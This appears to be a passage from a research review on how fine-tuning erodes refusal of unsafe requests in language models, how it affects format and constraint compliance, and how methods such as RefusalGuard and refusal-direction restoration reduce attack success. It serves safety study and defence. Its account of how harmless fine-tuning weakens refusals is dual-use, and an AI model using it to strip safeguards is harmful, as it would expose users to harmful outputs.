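Researchers often run experiments like these only once because they are expensive. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed. It trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly and tested them on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Fine-tuning made the models fulfil substantially more of the requests in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. It varied most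 for Llama after four passes through Dolly, when the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. A difference of several percentage points between two fine-tuned models may therefore be due to chance.

Fraser and colleagues also had Llama write its own answers to the questions in both datasets and then trained it on those. This did far less damage, so the loss of refusals seems to depend on the new answers rather than on fine-tuning itself. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them should change its weights less.

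### Harmfulness and refusal can move apart

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety score is hard to interpret unless researchers also check that the model learned its task and can still write coherently. They fine-tuned four small models on five datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests. They used one automatic judge to check whether each response was harmful and another to check whether the model had complied or refused.

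The two judges' scores could move in opposite directions. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, its harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes, while its compliance with unsafe requests rose overall. A model can comply without doing harm, for example by giving only general information, and a weak model may comply but give an unusable answer. In all four models, compliance was generally more common than harm. A study that measures only harmful output can therefore miss that a model has begun to refuse less often.

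Fine-tuning on harmless tasks did not always make models more harmful, either. The table compares the original models with the fine-tuned copies that did best at their task.

| % of responses judged harmful | Original model | After school mathematics | After one-letter science answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 48.7 |
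| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 35.8 |

Mathematics training made Qwen3-4B much safer by this measure and barely changed the other models. Whether training made a model more or less safe could depend on the test. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests.

The large increases in the last column are mostly measurement error. After learning to answer science questions with a single letter, the Qwen models often answered unsafe requests with a single character too, and the judge labelled many of these replies harmful. A reply of "C" neither helps with the request nor refuses it. It is closer to a failure of format compliance, because the request didn't call for a single-character answer.

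None of these three studies tested format compliance separately on the same fine-tuned models. Qi and colleagues published before IFEval existed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues came closest, because their prompts specified how to write the final answer and a program extracted it. However, a model would have lost marks either for ignoring the format or for getting the answer wrong. The original Llama-3.2-1B scored only 19% on the science questions, which usually have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. It therefore probably broke the format often. Fine-tuning raised its score to 69%, but we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from better formatting.

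### Mathematical reasoning and stated constraints

The reverse pattern would be to lose format compliance but keep refusal. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the loss of format compliance. Its test, MathIF, adds one to three constraints, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a required closing phrase, to each of 420 mathematics problems. A program checks the constraints separately from the solution. The best of 23 reasoning models met every constraint in only 51% of the problems.

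To see whether reasoning training caused such failures, the team trained four models on mathematics in several ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Met every constraint | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitating long worked solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.5% | 28.4% |
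| Reinforcement learning with a reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Mathematics accuracy rose while the share of problems with every constraint met fell by up to half, so a general loss of ability can't explain the drop. The results for the other three models are less convincing. Without the extra reward, all nine of their scores fell, but by at most 2.1 percentage points, or nine problems out of 420.

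The last row of the table is surprising because the extra reward was unrelated to the constraints in MathIF. It only encouraged the model to put markers around its reasoning. Without those markers, a checker may treat the reasoning as part of the answer, and long reasoning will easily break a word limit or a ban on commas. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested six reasoning models with the same questions and instructions, and found that they complied much less often when the instruction applied to the reasoning instead of the answer. Some of Qwen2.5-7B's apparent loss may therefore come from an unclear boundary between reasoning and answer. The reward did not help the two models that specialised in mathematics.

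Another possibility is that long reasoning weakens the instruction's influence on a model's answer. Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, just before its answer. The model then met all the constraints in 59% of problems, up from 44%, so it had been able to meet many of the constraints it was breaking. Its share of correct solutions fell from 70% to 64%.

Reasoning can have this effect without any further training. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when prompted to reason step by step. So a reasoning model's low score may come from how it answers during the test, even if training has left its ability to follow constraints intact.

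### More consistent, but not simply better or worse

Mathematics training can also raise scores for format compliance. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two base models with reinforcement learning on about 7,500 mathematics problems, then sampled 32 answers to each IFEval prompt. The average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 7.9 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 and 11.4 points.

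Training that makes a model more consistent can raise its average success rate while making it always fail on some prompts where it used to succeed occasionally. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each of two prompts. It then has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts at either one. If training raises the chance of success to 40% on one prompt and lowers it to zero on the other, the average doubles to 20%, but the model now always fails on the second prompt. In the experiment, prompts with mixed results did move towards complete success or complete failure.

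Training on constraints made the models less likely to solve competition mathematics problems, even with many attempts, and more likely to begin with an answer instead of working step by step. Wei and colleagues found that controlling how the response began changed the models' chances of finding a solution. At least part of the decline therefore came from a change in the first few words of the response, not from a loss of mathematical ability.

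These results don't flatly contradict those of Fu and colleagues. MathIF attaches constraints to problems that reasoning training teaches a model to discuss at length, while most IFEval prompts are everyday writing tasks. Base models can also improve a lot with any training that makes their answers tidier. Wei and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so the smaller differences they found may not be reliable.

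### Whether refusal survives reasoning training

A double dissociation would require that refusal remain intact in the same models whose format compliance fell. Fu and colleagues did not test refusal, so their study cannot show one.

Results from other models suggest that refusal might survive reinforcement learning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved reasoning while safety stayed the same or improved on five tests. Training models to imitate worked solutions may be riskier, since Fraser and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on long reasoning examples increased safety risks even more than other fine-tuning did. A similar method nearly halved Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on MathIF, so this kind of training might damage both refusal and instruction-following.

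The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could measure an instruction-tuned model's refusals and format compliance before and after training it on mathematics. The model would need to refuse reliably at the start, because a base model refuses too rarely for a decline to show.

### What changes when refusal weakens

Studies that protect or repair refusal give some evidence about which components fine-tuning alters. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, start from the finding that a range of directions in activation space can control refusal. They identify a small set of these directions in the original model and discourage fine-tuning from changing activations along them:

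training loss = task loss + *λ* × (size of the change along the refusal directions)²

A larger *λ* protects refusal more strongly. Changes in other directions aren't penalized, so the model can still use them to learn the task. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on harmless data. An attack succeeds when the model gives a harmful response to a request from AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts.

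| Training data | Attack success, ordinary → protected | Task accuracy, ordinary → protected |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 36% → 3.5% | 81.0% → 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 35% → 4.0% | 79.2% → 77.5% |
| General instructions | 37% → 4.8% | 82.7% → 80.4% |

Protecting refusal lowered accuracy by only about two points, so the model could learn most of what it needed without changing the refusal directions. However, the two methods also differ in what they train: ordinary fine-tuning changed the model's weights, while *RefusalGuard* learned edits to its activations. A cleaner comparison used the same kind of edits with and without the penalty. A moderate penalty reduced attack success from 41% to 12% and lowered task performance by only about one point.

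By the end of training without the penalty, activations on harmful prompts were 32% weaker along the original refusal directions. The directions had also moved, by 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no change. The middle and later layers changed most. Asif and Amiri do not say which data they used for this analysis, and their main experiments use a few harmful examples, so the figures may not apply to harmless fine-tuning.

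Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, examined a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical data. At the layer they studied, the output along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker than in the original model. Almost all of this loss came from a weaker signal from earlier layers rather than from changes to the layer's own weights, so the layer could still contribute to a refusal if it received the right input.

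The team's repair adds the original refusal direction *r* back to the layer's output:

*h′* = *h* + *βr*

The amount *β* is large when the output resembles outputs for harmful prompts and close to zero otherwise. This cut the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 6% in the medical Llama and from 66% to 1% in a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned on finance. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests changed by at most about three points across five models. The refusal rate for harmless requests changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points.

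The original direction worked better than one taken from the fine-tuned model, which suggests that fine-tuning left much of the refusal mechanism usable. This would fit a process in which harm detectors feed a later decision to refuse, and fine-tuning mostly damages the steps before that decision. But the analysis of separate layers covers only one model, and neither defence was tested separately for format compliance. The results show that refusal is largely separable from knowledge of medicine or finance, but they don't show that it is separable from keeping to a word limit.

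Chhabra and colleagues tested whether the repaired models remembered instructions over several turns. Scores rose for two models and fell for three. Judging from the percentages, the test used only about 69 conversations per model, and every score was below 30%, so it would have detected only large effects.

### Effects on the four kinds of compliance

No study in the table below measured how damage to one kind of compliance affects obedience to system rules. The results for system rules come from training meant to improve obedience to them. Zheng and colleagues found that such training improved refusal when the prompt contained written safety rules. *HIPO* (2026), another method for improving obedience to system prompts, reduced the success of attacks more than several other training methods did, even when the prompt contained no safety rules.

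In the refusal column, "risen" means a model resisted harmful requests more often. The row on directly weakening refusal comes from Young's tests of altered models, which come closest to measuring format compliance in models that have lost refusals.

| Intervention | Format compliance | System rules | Refusal | Multi-step adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions (Qi and colleagues; Fraser and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Fallen | Not measured |
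| Fine-tuning on harmless data with refusal protected (Asif and Amiri) | Not measured | Not measured | Nearly unchanged | Not measured |
| Training on long mathematical reasoning (Fu and colleagues) | Fallen, clearly in one model of four | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics (Wei and colleagues) | Risen on average | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
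| Weakening refusal directly (Young) | Mostly unchanged | Not measured | Fallen | Not measured |
| Restoring the refusal direction (Chhabra and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Risen | Unchanged overall |
| Training on format rules that users contradict (Zheng and colleagues) | Risen | Risen | Risen | Risen in short conversations, in one model |
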